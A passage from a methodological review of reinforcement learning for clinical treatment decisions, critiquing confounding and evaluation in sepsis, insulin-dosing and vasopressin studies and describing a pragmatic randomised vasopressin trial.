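The 10% threshold would have ruled out importance sampling in the Gottesman team's 2018 sepsis experiment, where fewer than 1% of the test patients counted toward the estimate. The E-value step, as Rhee carried it out, has the weakness described earlier. Rhee derived the checklist from one stroke registry and says it still needs outside validation.

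### How many studies comply?

Smit and colleagues reviewed 79 studies. Only 30 fully reported the five parts of a target trial that the reviewers assessed, and only seven covered all three assumptions needed to interpret a difference in outcomes as an effect of treatment.

| Assumption | Not mentioned | Mentioned only | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysis adjusts for all confounders | 25 studies | 34 | 20 |
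| Every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment | 54 | 5 | 20 |
| A treatment has the same effect however it is assigned | 70 | 9 | No check exists |

Studies using reinforcement learning mentioned these assumptions less often than studies using methods from epidemiology. Of the 26 that used real patient data, 13 plotted patients' outcomes against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. This plot made random doses look good in the AI Clinician dispute, and Smit and colleagues recommend abandoning it because it ignores confounders completely. Nine of the 13 studies reported no other evaluation of their policy, and another two studies did not evaluate their policy at all.

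The review included work published from 2005 to early 2023, so we can't use it to judge whether the 2019 guidelines changed anything. It also measured only what researchers wrote down, and they may have thought carefully about confounding without naming the assumption, or named it without giving it much thought.

More recent evidence isn't much better. Spear and colleagues cite six studies of sepsis treatment and ventilation and say that work in these areas has neither described a target trial nor checked whether weighting balanced the patient groups. Rhee applied the six-step checklist to three well-known papers (the AI Clinician and two others, from 2024 and 2025). None reported fitted Q-evaluation or the last three steps. Criticizing the AI Clinician for omitting fitted Q-evaluation is a little unfair, since it came before the 2019 paper that Spear and colleagues credit with the method,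 but the method was available by the time of the later two papers.

### Applying the questions to inferred objectives

The studies that infer objectives do poorly on the first question. As described earlier, several either acknowledge that their data omit some reasons for treatment or assume that there are no hidden confounders.

The requirement is also stricter for objectives than for policies because information that affects only the treatment can mislead IRL too, as in the bed shortage example. Gottesman and colleagues ask for "any information that was used by clinicians in their decision making", which would include a bed shortage. But the reason they give is confounding, so a reader who checked only for confounders would overlook the shortage.

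It would be more informative to measure the sample for an inferred objective by counting the decisions that could distinguish one objective from another. Counting the patients who match a policy is the wrong measure, because every recorded decision contributes to the fit. In the ventilation study by Yu and colleagues, if ventilator status changed two or three times per admission, only about 280 to 420 of the roughly 150,000 test steps would contain a change. A decision to leave the ventilator on can be informative too, but staff probably didn't reconsider it every ten minutes. The number of doctors also matters, because a thousand decisions by one cautious doctor mostly show what that doctor does.

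As for future behaviour, IRL was supposed to recover clinicians' unstated wish to keep doses low, and so prevent the overdosing that Gottesman and colleagues describe. But the readable reward of Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez can't directly penalise a high dose, and the additive reward of Chang and colleagues led to higher doses than clinicians gave. A hospital that optimised either reward could still overdose patients.

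The guidelines also leave open how to check whether an inferred reward is correct. A trial can test whether a policy saves lives by counting deaths, but no patient outcome can confirm or refute a claim that doctors care twice as much about urine output as about heart rate. Patients might do well under a policy that maximises a reward no doctor holds, or badly under one that matches the doctors' aims exactly, if those aims are mistaken. Experts can reject absurd rewards but, as discussed earlier, have trouble choosing among reasonable ones.

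A standard for inferred objectives would therefore need a different kind of test, such as predicting what doctors will do when their circumstances change. In the earlier example of a hospital with a safer way to raise blood pressure, the two rewards favoured different treatments. Before a hospital introduced such a treatment, researchers could publish what each reward predicts, then compare the predictions with what doctors prescribe. This would eliminate some rewards, though doctors might also switch because of a new guideline. At a minimum, researchers could report their preferred reward along with every other reward they found that fits the decisions about equally well.

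### The insulin trial

A policy, unlike a reward, can be tested on patients. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, reviewed 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 and found them concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health. They list problems with transparency, data availability and fit with clinicians' routines as remaining barriers to everyday use.

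One policy learned from records did reach patients in Shanghai. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to train a system that recommends insulin doses. One part of the system predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to a dose, and another learns which doses to recommend by testing them on those predictions. The second part also learns to imitate physicians, which keeps its doses within their usual range. A language model extracted symptoms from patients' notes, which gave the system some information missing from laboratory results.

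The insulin-dosing system was tested in stages. In a simulation with 40 past patients, the system and 15 physicians recommended doses, which were compared with an expert panel's. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians. This measures agreement with experts, so it can't show whether the patients would have done better. At another hospital, a panel that didn't know which plan was which preferred the system's plan to the treating physician's in about 65% of comparisons.

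Next, endocrinologists reviewed the system's recommendations for 20 current patients at the bedside. They reviewed the plans again at least two weeks later and adopted 77.5% of them, more than at the first review. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. But trust is not evidence that the doses are right, and it could make physicians less likely to notice a bad one.

In the final stage, 16 patients received treatment guided by the system for five days. Physicians accepted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last 24 hours, and time in the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below that range hardly changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia.

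The trial was prospective but had no control group. The hospital had admitted these patients to improve their blood sugar, and regular meals, close monitoring and ordinary insulin adjustment would probably have improved it without the system. The trial therefore shows that physicians could use the system for a few days in a small group of patients without obvious harm, but not that it doses better than they do. Wang and colleagues call for a larger randomised trial.

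Insulin dosing is also an easier case than sepsis treatment. Staff measure blood sugar several times a day and can correct a poor dose within hours. The aim is fairly uncontroversial, and the training data came from patients without acute illness or surgery. But the reward is based on blood sugar, and a five-day trial can't show whether patients have fewer complications years later.

### The vasopressin rule

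*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study but involved no prospective treatment. It examined when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

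The design avoids some of the AI Clinician's problems because the model chooses only whether to start one drug, instead of choosing among 25 dose combinations, and uses one-hour steps. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. It would also have started it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

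At least 56% of the patients never received vasopressin although the rule would have started it, so following the rule would go well beyond refining current practice. The record lacked the source of infection and how long doctors took to control it. If a doctor didn't add a second drug because the patient was moving to comfort care, and the patient then died, the death would count as evidence against departing from the rule.

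Kalimouttou and colleagues did more than most to address confounding. They calculated E-values, added hospital and intensive care unit features, and repeated the analysis in narrower groups, including patients who received vasopressin. They also tested an outcome that the rule should not affect, which was whether death fell in an odd or even time block. That test can detect some errors in the analysis, but probably not unmeasured severity of illness, which would increase deaths in both odd and even blocks.

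A rough calculation shows how much hidden confounding the main result could withstand. About 41% of the external patients died, and at that rate an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.88. The usual formula for the E-value takes the inverse, *RR* = 1/0.88 = 1.14, and gives

*E* = *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)) ≈ 1.5

An unrecorded factor could therefore explain the whole benefit if it raised both the chance of departing from the rule and the risk of death by about 50%. Decisions to limit treatment could easily have effects that large.

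Earlier randomised trials are another reason for caution. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 framework to help clinicians read such studies, cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) with drugs of this type, and describes the benefit in the vasopressin study as larger than expected. The vasopressin study's result is 0.88 on the same scale, just inside that interval, so the two results don't contradict each other. The trials also compared giving the drug with not giving it, while the rule is about when to start. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

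### What has reached a randomised trial?

Other recent policies have been tested only on past patient records. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a system that learned from a European registry of treatments for a stomach infection, and warns against using it to treat patients yet. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, from August 2026, limited its recommendations to intensities of herbal treatment that doctors had already used, in line with the 2019 advice to stay near current practice. It still presents the policy as a hypothesis for trials, partly because patients whose care agreed with it may simply have had better care overall.

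Reinforcement learning can be tested in large randomised trials, as *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows. But that trial tested a system that encourages physical activity, so it provides no evidence about treatment policies learned from clinicians' decisions.

A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is testing when to add vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes two strategies: adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, or waiting until it reaches 0.4. Each hospital switches between the strategies in a randomised order, and patients follow the strategy in force when they start treatment. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

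A doctor in the trial can still withhold vasopressin from a patient who is moving to comfort care. But that patient stays in the group set by the hospital's current strategy, so the decision can't make one strategy look better, as it could with old records. If the lower threshold saves lives, the result will support starting earlier, which the learned rule generally recommends. It won't validate the rule, which bases each patient's start time on many measurements. Testing that would require hospitals to randomise patients between the rule and ordinary care.
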